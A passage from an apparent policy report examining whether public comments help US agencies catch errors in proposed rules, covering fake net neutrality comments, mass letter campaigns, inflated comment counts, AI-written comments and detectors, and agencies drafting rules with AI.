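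Officials do seem to want comments of this kind. In a 2024 survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which Tran and colleagues cite, Rachel Topazian and two colleagues found that respondents valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. The respondents were describing their own work at a single agency, so their answers are better evidence of what they looked for in comments than of what they changed because of them.

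To measure how much evidence commenters supply, Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out duplicates and PDF submissions shorter than two pages. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. The researchers see little support in these results for the idea that companies achieve information capture through comments alone.

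These numbers are a poor measure of the quality of the evidence. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for about 55 per cent of such citations. Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for and could not see how it affected officials.

Counting citations also misses some of the best error reports. The consultant noticed the implausible burning hours in the boiler analysis by comparing the department's own results with one another, which requires no outside source. A hospital manager who knows the price in her gas contract might also have nothing to cite.

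### Changed wording and corrected errors

An agency can adopt a commenter's words without correcting an error. The new wording may only be clearer, or it may give a company an exemption it wanted, or even introduce a mistake.

In 2022, public comments changed a decision by Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, but it is hard to tell whether they corrected an error or altered a value judgement. Medicare was deciding when to cover a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and it had proposed to exclude people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, came from people who identified themselves as relatives or carers of someone with Down syndrome. According to *A review of public comments*, this campaign led Medicare to remove the exclusion. Officials may have overlooked a fact about these patients, or they may have weighed caution against access and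 then changed their minds, and the edit to the text would be the same either way.

A real correction, however, may hardly change the wording. Suppose an engineer points out that an emission limit of 0.5 should be 0.05. The corrected sentence is almost identical to the old one, so software that compares texts could easily count it as unchanged. Fan and Yao had a similar problem. Their software labelled 58 of the most heavily commented obligations as lightly edited. They then read the obligations themselves and asked whether a company would have to behave differently under the new version. By that test, only 15 obligations were lightly edited.

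A larger gap is that Spangher and colleagues did not analyse disputes over an agency's reasoning, for example when a rule rests on one scientific finding and a commenter challenges it with another. They tracked provisions that require, forbid or permit something, and they say in a footnote that they left disputes over reasoning for future work.

Many serious errors are in the reasoning behind a rule. In the boiler rule, the assumption about heat, the random assignment of boilers and the odd burning hours were all in the economic analysis, not in the provisions. If the department had corrected all three and still found the same standard justified, the provisions would not have changed. DOCKET would then contain the department's replies to these comments but no sign of a correction.

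To measure error detection directly, researchers would need a list of the errors in a set of proposals. They could then check which errors commenters reported and which agencies fixed. Without such a list, researchers can't tell whether two corrections in a rule mean that commenters caught its only two mistakes or two out of fifty.

### A disputed model of car safety

In 2018 the EPA and NHTSA proposed relaxing the fuel-economy and emission standards set for cars in 2012. They estimated that this would save society more than $500 billion and prevent 12,700 road deaths.

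The second estimate depended on a long chain of modelling. The agencies said weaker standards would allow safer vehicle designs and lead people to replace old cars sooner. An error about how long people keep old cars, or how far they drive them, would therefore affect the estimated number of deaths.

Outside experts criticized the model. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued that the change would make driving more dangerous. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, called the analysis "riddled with econometric errors". It said the assumptions about the mix of cars on the road, travel and safety contradicted basic economic theory, and that the agencies had withheld information the public needed to check their work. *An Evaluation of NHTSA’s Economics-based Modeling* (2018), a technical critique, reports that a wide range of experts doubted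 both headline estimates as soon as the agencies announced them.

Outsiders could thus scrutinise a complicated government model without AI, at least when well-resourced organisations thought the stakes were high enough. It is harder to establish which errors their comments corrected. One would have to trace an objection through the agencies' answer in the 2020 final rule to a changed equation or assumption, and rule out that the agencies' own staff had found the same fault.

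Later events do not settle whether comments found errors. EPA and NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule* (2020), a July notice, corrected technical errors in the final rule long after the comment period had closed. A new president can also reopen a rule whether or not anyone has found a mistake in it. NHTSA (2021) proposed revised standards, citing an executive order that President Biden had signed on his first day in office.

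### The climate report that the EPA dropped

The effect of comments is easier to see in the EPA's recent repeal of its endangerment finding. In 2009 the agency determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and its climate standards for vehicles depended on that finding. In 2025 it proposed to rescind the finding, citing a report the Department of Energy had published in July. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors, all prominent sceptics of mainstream climate science.

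According to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University led 85 climate scientists who reviewed the report and judged it "not scientifically credible". A group of 114 public health researchers also filed a rebuttal with the EPA.

Readers could check some of the alleged faults. The epidemiologist Kristie Ebi told the same outlet that the report cited her work on crops misleadingly. It correctly said that some crops grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, but it left out her findings on their nutritional value. At twice the level of carbon dioxide, wheat and rice contained about 10 per cent less protein and about 30 per cent less of the B vitamins. A reader who checked only whether the citation was accurate would have missed the omission.

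The Energy Department ran its own consultation on the report, which closed on 2 September with nearly 350 comments. The department said this comment period served as the peer review that the law requires for important scientific reports, according to E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*. It declined to say whether it would respond to the comments or publish a final version. Internal reviewers on the department's own staff had also called parts of the report "misleading" and "not factual", Vergano (2026) reported in *Scientific American*.

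The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026. In a footnote to the final rule, it wrote that "in light of concerns raised by some commenters" it was not relying on the report for any aspect of the decision. It instead based the repeal on law, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to set emission standards in response to global climate change and that it therefore could not resolve the remaining scientific controversies in this rule.

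So scientists had identified errors in the evidence, and the EPA had considered their objections and withdrawn the evidence, but the repeal went ahead on other grounds. The agency also did not concede that the scientists were right. NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its head, Lee Zeldin, "continues to harbor concerns" about much of the science behind the 2009 finding.

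The comments may deserve only part of the credit for the report's removal. In January 2026, a federal judge had ruled that the Energy Department broke the law when it set up the group that wrote the report. Lawyers at the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program think this ruling and the strong scientific opposition together probably persuaded the EPA that relying on the report would be legally risky. Dessler said the agency dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court". Former EPA attorney Meghan Greenfield said in E&E News' *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal* that she saw no plausible way to base the final rule on science without the report.

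The duty to respond probably helped, because keeping the report would have required the EPA to answer the objections to it. The EPA dropped the report, so it didn't have to say which objections were correct.

Any error still in the repeal is now most likely a legal one. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies rarely changed their policy in response to comments on a rule's legal foundation, though they replied to these in much more detail than to other comments. Within a day of the repeal, environmental groups had promised to challenge it in court.

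## What mass campaigns and fake comments did to the process

The scientists who objected to the climate report signed their names and set out their evidence. But a large docket can also contain hundreds of thousands of copies of one letter, some submitted under the names of people who never saw it. The most extreme case, from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, gives some idea of whether many worthless comments keep an agency from noticing good ones.

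### Mass, falsely attributed and computer-generated

In 2021 the political scientist Steven Balla and several co-authors defined three types of troublesome comment in *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. A single comment can belong to all three types. Mass comments arrive when a proposal draws far more responses than usual, for instance thousands at an agency used to a few dozen. The report concentrates on campaigns in which organisations get their supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters. A falsely attributed comment is submitted under the name of someone who did not send it. A computer-generated comment is one written by software.

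Mass campaigns are mainly a burden. Danielle Schulkin, a lawyer at the Conference, explains in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) that staff have to process the duplicate comments even though they contain little new information. Anyone else who uses the docket has to page through them too. This makes errors harder to catch, since a small charity that wants to check an industry's claims must first find those claims among the duplicates.

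False attribution can pass off a layperson's opinion as an expert's or make a company's objection look like the view of local residents. Software makes both kinds of deception easier. However, some participants in the Conference's discussions thought bots might also be useful, for example to find "typos, broken links, and incorrect legal citations in proposed rules".

### Eighteen million fakes

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments, a record. In 2021 the office of New York attorney general Letitia James reported, after an investigation, that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

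Both sides of the dispute benefited from fake comments. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used automated software to send 7.7 million comments under fake names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Another 1.6 million fake comments supported the existing rules, and the investigators had not found out who sent them.

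The industry's campaign hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead they made up responses and attached real people's names without asking them. Some of the personal details came from a data breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The largest supplier, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million fake comments. Two others, LCX Digital Media and Lead ID, independently fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers, The Independent reported.

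Three of the companies, including Fluent, agreed in 2021 to pay a total of $4.4 million. The other three settled in 2023 for $615,000, of which LCX and its principals owed $500,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The broadband companies faced no penalty. The attorney general's office said it had no evidence that they "had direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

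The docket contained warning signs. Only about 6 per cent of the comments were unique, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, and on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second.

### What the commission still found

If fake comments can bury useful ones, they should have done so in this proceeding. Handan-Nader (2022), in *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?*, examined nearly 24 million of its comments, probably including some of the three million that arrived after the deadline. There were too many to compare by hand, so the study combined a fast search program with a language model to estimate what share of the comments' relevant information the commission had cited.

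Fake comments outnumbered the others three to one, but the commission still cited much of the relevant information. It relied on interest groups, as regulators had long done. A trade association or consumer group typically sends a long document under its own name, so staff can find its arguments without searching through millions of form letters.

This is good evidence that the fake comments did not stop the commission from gathering specialised information. It is weaker evidence about errors that only an individual knows about. Net neutrality had wealthy companies and experienced campaigners on both sides, who together could supply most of the legal and economic arguments. A hospital manager with an unusual gas contract may have no association to speak for her, and officials who rely on interest groups could miss her letter. A citation also suggests only that staff found a comment, not that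 they accepted it.

The fakes probably did not swing the decision either, because they were almost evenly split, with 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against. The data scientist Jeff Kao analysed the docket at the time and concluded that more than 99 per cent of the unique comments written by people favoured keeping the rules, Fortune (2017) reported. The commission would have kept the rules if it had followed the genuine comments, but it approved the repeal that December, when the fraud was already becoming clear, as Walker (2021) points out in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*.

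A political effect is harder to rule out. According to Arbel, the industry campaign was meant to provide "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The appearance of public support may have made the vote easier to defend, even if it changed nobody's mind.

### How the EPA treats form letters

Most mass campaigns involve real people who agreed to send the letter. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined how the EPA responded to 1,049 such campaigns on 22 rules between 2012 and 2017. The agency cited the campaigns less often than other comments. Its final rules generally did not include the changes commenters requested, and were least likely to include those requested by campaigns.

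Prasad, one of the co-authors, gave more detailed figures in a summary of an earlier version of the study, which covered 21 rules. Half of the 1,244 campaigns had 408 submissions or fewer, and only 2 had more than 500,000. The campaigns' letters averaged 223 words and mostly expressed support or opposition, whereas companies and organisations often sent technical, legal or economic information. One consumer group's comment on a climate rule was 16 pages long.

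The researchers searched the EPA's published responses for 720 campaigns and 417 comments from companies and organisations. They also compared what each comment asked for with what changed in the rule on five points: who it covered, which substances it covered, the outcomes it required, its deadlines, and its monitoring and reporting standards.

| | Mass campaigns | Comments from companies and organisations |
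|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA referred to each | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged the form letters as regularly as the other comments but said much less about them. Balla and colleagues think this is because the law requires agencies to respond to relevant points, and form letters contain few.

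The difference in the last row is harder to interpret. Campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter requirements or more time. The EPA may therefore have preferred the companies' requests or found their evidence more convincing, regardless of how many people sent each letter. Some of the matches will also be coincidence, because 18 of the 21 rules changed in several directions at once.

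These results are fairly reassuring about catching errors. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), the working paper behind the article, concluded that campaigns had not turned rulemaking into "notice and spam". If a form letter mentions a mistake, officials need to read it only once, and the other copies make the mistake harder to overlook. Staff are probably most likely to overlook a paragraph that one supporter has added to a form letter about her own situation, since they may take her letter for another copy.

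### Half a million comments that were not there

Few dockets are large enough for any of this to matter. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, analysed 19.77 million published comments from 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov. The average of about 317 per docket is misleading because a few dockets attract most of the comments. Dockets rarely reach 100,000 comments. These figures exclude the net neutrality comments because the Federal Communications Commission runs its own system.

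Large dockets are becoming more common. Agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Some of the early figures are unreliable because agencies moved gradually to the website where comments are published. Marcum and Paine found that the later growth did not come from agencies opening more dockets. More proposals now set off a large, organised response.

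One of these was a 2026 proposal by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to change the rules for more than $1 trillion a year in federal grants and other assistance. It would require political appointees to review discretionary grants before agencies could award them. News outlets reported about 500,000 comments, and McKenzie (2026), writing for the American Institute of Physics, reported 496,769.

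That number came from regulations.gov, and it was wrong. In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), the data engineer Abigail Haddad and the former White House statistician Christopher Marcum showed that a single submission could inflate the displayed total. When they tested this on a proposal about wilderness land, its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They guessed that the true figure for the grants rule was close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then, but OMB eventually posted 164,654.

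The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, fixed the fault in the comment counts in September 2026 but did not correct the old totals, according to Marcum and Haddad (2026) in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. They compared the totals with the number of comments posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that most matched closely, but a few did not. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that someone had inflated the total, but they could think of no other explanation.

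A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have an innocent explanation. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, so it posted only 2,095 of the 121,798 comments it received on its rule about which waters federal law protects.

An inflated comment total misleads journalists and anyone else who treats it as a measure of public opinion. It does not hide any error reports, because it adds nothing for officials to read.

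The real comments on the grants rule mixed opinion with criticism that OMB could check. For *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to classify roughly the first 51,000. About 94 per cent opposed the rule, and roughly two-thirds objected to the politicisation of grant decisions, which is largely a disagreement about values. But about 6,900 comments cited the section on review by political appointees. A food-bank volunteer complained that OMB had not even tried to quantify the effects on states, charities and hospitals. OMB's own regulatory office had classed the rule as not economically significant. If the volunteer was right, an ordinary member of the public had noticed a gap in the analysis.

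### Opinion, staff time and trust

Fake comments do more damage when an agency, or anyone else, wants to know what the public thinks. Handan-Nader concluded that the net neutrality fakes may have distorted the commission's picture of how many people each side had mobilised. Genuine campaigns do provide that kind of information. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord matched millions of comments to the groups behind them and found that public interest groups had mobilised most of them, with 100 organisations accounting for more than 80 per cent. A fake campaign makes its sponsor appear to have a following like those groups have.

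The problem affected several agencies. The Wall Street Journal sent surveys to people listed as commenters on several agencies' websites, and 41 per cent of the 19,000 who replied said they had never submitted a comment, according to Brookings. Many of these names came from the net neutrality docket, and others from agencies that oversee labour, consumer finance and energy. The true share of fakes could be quite different, because people whose names were misused had more reason to answer the survey. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that an earlier net neutrality docket, from 2014, had similar faults.

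People disagree about how much a distorted picture of opinion matters. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB official who studies public comments, told Stat News that no administration would let the comment totals on the grants rule affect its final decision (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026). Some participants in the Administrative Conference's discussions wanted to discourage mass campaigns altogether because rulemaking is not a popular vote. However, an essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public views more seriously.

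Opinions can also reveal an agency's error in at least one case. According to The Regulatory Review, some participants thought mass comments could help an agency judge how many people will comply with a rule. Thousands of letters from people who say they will not comply are evidence against the agency's forecast of compliance, but that evidence is worthless if the letters are fake.

Reading the comments takes staff time, but a limited amount. Form letters made up only about 16 per cent of the grants comments that Marcum and Haddad classified, which left roughly 43,000 with their own wording. Not all of these were spontaneous, because scientific societies had given their members online writing tools. If an official spent two minutes on each, reading them would take about eight months of full-time work. A team of ten could finish in under a month, and could read the full docket, which was more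 than three times as large, in a little under three months. OMB had proposed to put the rule into effect in October, less than three months after comments closed, so a team that read the full docket would have had almost no time left to investigate anything it found.

Large dockets may therefore slow an agency down or make it hurry. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* reviews earlier research suggesting that mass participation can prolong rulemaking, although few researchers have tested how a campaign's size affects the outcome. The tax officials who handled the digital-assets proposal reported no substantial delay. Marcum and Paine, who both read and answered public comments as federal officials, worry less about delay than that a high total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule.

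The effect on trust is the hardest to assess. Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic member of the Federal Communications Commission, said the repeal process had "turned a blind eye to all kinds of corruption in our public record". In ABA Journal's *What is the FCC going to do about millions of bot comments*, Kao said it was concerning that the commission had not changed its procedure afterwards, because "we all start to lose a little bit of faith in our democracy". Both were close to the case, though, and the wider public may barely have noticed.

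Lost trust could still affect error detection, because an engineer who believes that nobody reads the comments may not bother to report a mistake. The number of comments is rising, but when a few campaigns account for most of them, the total would not show that some engineers had stopped commenting.

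## What changes when AI writes the comments?

Researchers could sort through millions of the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 because the comments repeated one another. A language model can write a differently worded letter for every supporter of a campaign, which makes that kind of sorting much harder.

### How software recognises a form letter

The software that agencies use to group form letters relies on near-duplicate detection. A common method is to cut each comment into short, overlapping sequences of words and compare the sequences:

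similarity = sequences found in both comments ÷ distinct sequences found in either

Suppose a trade group gives its members a one-sentence letter: "The new rule would make it too expensive to heat my small bakery." Its 13 words form 11 overlapping three-word sequences, such as "the new rule" and "new rule would". One member sends the letter unchanged, another changes "bakery" to "café", and a third asks a chatbot to rephrase it.

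| Comment | Sequences shared with the original | Distinct sequences in the two together | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| "The new rule would make it too expensive to heat my small café." | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| "Under this proposal, my little bakery could no longer afford its heating." | 0 | 21 | 0 |

A small edit lowers the score less in a longer letter. In a 200-word letter, changing one word in the middle alters only three of the 198 sequences, so the score is 195/201, or 0.97. A paraphrase of a letter that long would probably share a few stock phrases with it, such as the name of the rule, and score slightly above 0.

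If staff set the software to group everything that scores above 0.8, 10,000 lightly edited copies become one item to read, but 10,000 paraphrases remain separate items. Dooling and Febrizio foresaw this problem in their Brookings article.

Campaigns were disguising their letters before chatbots existed. Max Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, explains how one campaign of 1.3 million net neutrality comments worked. Its software built each sentence from a series of slots, each filled with one of several interchangeable phrases. Eight slots with three phrases each give 6,561 (3⁸) versions of a single sentence. Two versions might share few word sequences, but the same phrases kept turning up in the same places, so researchers could work out the template afterwards, whereas a language model can vary its comments without using a template.

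Outside researchers will have more trouble too. Judge-Lord identified which groups had organised which comments by looking for shared text, with methods that also underlie plagiarism detection. If AI rewrites every letter, the shared text that links a comment to its organiser disappears. Software that compares meaning could still group the paraphrases, but some agencies, such as the US tax agency, don't have it.

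### The tax agency's 44,821 comments

The tax agency has already received comments written with AI. GAO's July 2026 report confirmed that some commenters on the agency's August 2023 digital-assets proposal had reported using it. Others complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions and that their own concerns would be harder to hear. A December 2023 proposal about a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates.

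Nobody knows how many of the 44,821 comments AI wrote. Officials told GAO in January 2026 that they had no way to identify them. Their litigation software can detect near-duplicates, and it helped them find duplicates in the digital-assets docket and sort comments by how closely they addressed the proposal, but they had used it on only about five proposed rules. They sometimes find it slower than working by hand, because someone has to upload the comments and set up accounts. The agency's lawyers would also have to decide whether analysing comments with AI satisfies the Administrative Procedure Act.

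Even so, the officials said neither docket delayed them much. They finished the digital-assets rule in two parts, 11 and 16 months after proposing it.

This is some of the best evidence available that an agency can cope with a docket partly written by AI, but it has two limits. If only a small share of the comments were AI-written, the docket did little to test the agency. The second limit is that the officials were describing how long the work took, and a team can finish on time and still overlook an important paragraph in a comment.

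### Can anyone tell which comments AI wrote?

People have been bad at telling AI-written comments from human ones since before chatbots. In October 2019, Weiss trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on older public comments. A program then submitted the model's output to Medicaid.gov, where the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In four days it submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss then withdrew them.

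Weiss also asked 108 people, recruited online, to say whether individual comments came from a person or a machine. Even after practising on easier examples, they classified the machine-written comments correctly only 49.63 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. An official who regularly reads Medicaid comments might have done better, but today's chatbots write far better than GPT-2 did.

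Detection software estimates from the style of a text whether a model wrote it. Two recent attempts to use such software to measure the share of AI-written comments got very different results.

The low figure comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that its authors had an AI model write. They used a detector called Pangram to check 144 comments from two Federal Communications Commission proceedings, on telephone networks and satellites. It classed 91 per cent as fully human-written and two comments as fully AI-generated. Most of the commenters were companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign.

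The high figure comes from Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI detector. Lambert's *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes* (2026) reports that the company's software flagged 215 of 707 comments to the Department of Education about student aid as likely written by AI. The company had left out 417 comments shorter than 100 words. If people wrote all of those themselves, the AI share falls from 30 per cent of the tested comments to 19 per cent of the whole docket.

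Lambert, the company's marketing director, also warns that AI-written comments were concentrated on the most important topics, such as eligibility. Words to do with eligibility appeared in 84 per cent of the flagged comments, but this doesn't support the claim without a matching figure for the comments people wrote, which may have mentioned eligibility just as often.

The two dockets attracted different kinds of commenters, which may explain much of the gap. But the studies also used different detectors, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is real.

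At least one AI detector seems to mistake human writing for AI fairly rarely. Pew Research Center ran 490,000 web pages through Open Pangram. Among pages collected in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, it found significant signs of AI in 1.09 per cent of those on .com addresses and 0.41 per cent of those on .gov addresses. Hardly anyone was writing web pages with AI then, so nearly all of these must have been false positives. At the higher rate, a detector would wrongly flag about eight of 707 comments, far fewer than the 215 that Originality.ai flagged. However, Originality.ai's detector may be less accurate, and the error rate for public comments may differ from the rate for web pages.

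Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an agency that discarded every comment the software flagged would lose about 450 from a docket of 44,821 written entirely by people. There is less evidence on how often detectors miss AI-written text, and people can edit such text until the software passes it.

A detector's overall score can also hide how people use AI. In the satellite proceeding, Pangram gave a filing by Embratel TVSAT a middling score. The first seven of its 17 passages, which included a discussion of foreign ownership, scored 4 per cent or less. Several later passages scored above 50 per cent, and a list of proposals about reporting satellite positions scored 79 per cent. The Technology Policy Institute thinks the company's lawyers probably wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI to help draft the more routine ones.

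### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

The best-known recent case of suspicious comments involved the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which sets air-pollution rules for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules to encourage people to replace gas furnaces and water heaters with electric heat pumps. The rules set sales targets for heat pumps and charged a fee on new gas appliances. The district estimated that reducing smog this way would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

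Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. This one drew more than 20,000 emails from opponents, and the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

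Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The district's staff contacted 172 of the named senders to check whether they knew about the emails. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it.

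The five replies showed that at least three of the emails were falsely attributed, but the district was right to say that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch. People who had never written to the district may have been more likely to answer such a surprising question. They may also have been more likely to delete it as spam.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using AI tools in this campaign, although the company offers clients AI that personalises messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura he was highly sceptical of this denial. The district found the emails' language and metadata suspect but did not conclude that AI had generated them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Twenty-two state and local officials asked prosecutors to find out what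 had happened, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release. For now, the case is better evidence of falsely attributed comments than of AI-written ones.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored article, where he had good reason to exaggerate. The board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost. The rules would have passed if two members had switched from no to yes, so the emails could have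 been decisive without being the main reason for the opposition.

### Boards that vote and agencies that give reasons

A board like this has more reason to respond to the number of commenters on each side than a federal agency does, because the agency has to justify its rule from the written record. Bare statements of preference are therefore of limited use to an agency, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Role of Technology in Public Participation in the Regulatory Process*. But political appointees run most federal agencies, so the number of commenters may still have some influence there.

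The air district's board is made up of elected officials and appointees, who decide by voting. Many people expect politicians to vote against a rule if their constituents seem to hate it. The size of a letter campaign can therefore matter even if none of the letters contains a new fact.

The number of comments used to be a better guide to what constituents think, because writing to a public body took some effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that AI can reduce that effort to zero, and asked "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" Politicians probably can't tell which letters AI wrote by reading them. The Brennan Center describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails, half written by people and half by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators. It takes the results as a sign that officials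 cannot distinguish the two.

Because a board can be swayed by the number of comments, a campaign can defeat a sound rule as easily as a faulty one. It can also spread errors. Some speakers at the Los Angeles meeting called the rules a mandate, but officials said this was wrong because people could still have bought gas appliances.

Similar reports have come from elsewhere, mostly about state and local decisions:

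- In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters, according to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. A business group had paid the company. At least ten people said that they had never agreed to the letters sent in their names.
- In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, only to learn that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. CiviClick was involved there too.
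- In Ohio and other states, officials have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).
- In the United Kingdom, an AI-powered service can send a person's objection automatically to every housing project under review.

The Bay Area letters asked the air district to study the economic effects of its rule more thoroughly before enforcing it, and this spring the district's staff recommended a one-year delay. Green reports that staff had noticed the local pushback, but it isn't clear how much the letters contributed. If the economic analysis did have a gap, the request was sensible even though some of the supposed senders had never heard of it.

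### A real concern or nobody at all

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Cabaldon has introduced a bill that would let California's public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback. Both measures could exclude people who have useful information, such as a baker who knows what it costs to heat her shop and asks a chatbot to explain this to an agency. An AI detector that works correctly also wouldn't flag a fake letter that someone wrote without AI and signed with a stranger's name.

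Steven Balla drew a similar distinction in Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023). He said people's real worry is comments that are at once numerous, computer-generated and falsely attributed. The baker's comment is computer-generated, but it is neither one of many nor falsely attributed.

Many comments fall between hers and a forgery. A campaign's supporters may click a button, let the software write a letter and send it without reading it closely. They hold the opinion, but the details came from the model, and they may not be able to answer questions about them.

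An experiment suggests that even careful users may not learn much about a rule when AI helps them comment on it. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, asked people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education. Those who used it did not report understanding the policy any better, yet reviewers rated their comments higher. A well-written comment is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its sender understands the rule.

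How much it matters who wrote a comment depends on the error. If a comment points out a misplaced decimal or a citation to a nonexistent study, staff can check the draft themselves, so it makes no difference whether the sender was an engineer, a chatbot or someone using a false name. The same is true of many flaws in an agency's calculations, such as the implausible burning hours in the boiler analysis.

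AI-written comments pose a different problem when the comment itself is the evidence. An agency that wants to know what small bakeries pay for heating has to rely on real bakers to tell it. In 2019, Weiss's program was already inventing relevant personal experiences for people who did not exist. An agency that believes enough stories like that can put a new error into the rule, but if it stops believing personal stories, it may ignore a real baker who has found a mistake. An official can phone one baker and ask for her gas bill, but cannot do that for thousands of people.

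## What errors do AI-written drafts contain, and who has found them?

Officials can write proposals with the same chatbots that people use to comment on them. Outsiders can rarely tell from a published draft whether a model wrote any of it, so most of what they know about errors in such drafts comes from leaks, lawsuits and journalists who checked the references.

### A draft rule in 20 minutes

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of Google's Gemini writing regulations. The department's rules cover the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines, among other things. ProPublica reported on the department's plan to use Gemini for drafting rules in January 2026, drawing on internal records and interviews with six employees. One employee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a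 rule and staff could do the rest.

The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got back what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes for comment. One employee remembered that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. The presenter was unconcerned about the preamble, the long explanation that accompanies that text, and reportedly described most of it as "word salad". But an agency uses the preamble to set out its evidence and reasoning, and commenters need a clear account of both to find mistakes like those in the boiler rule.

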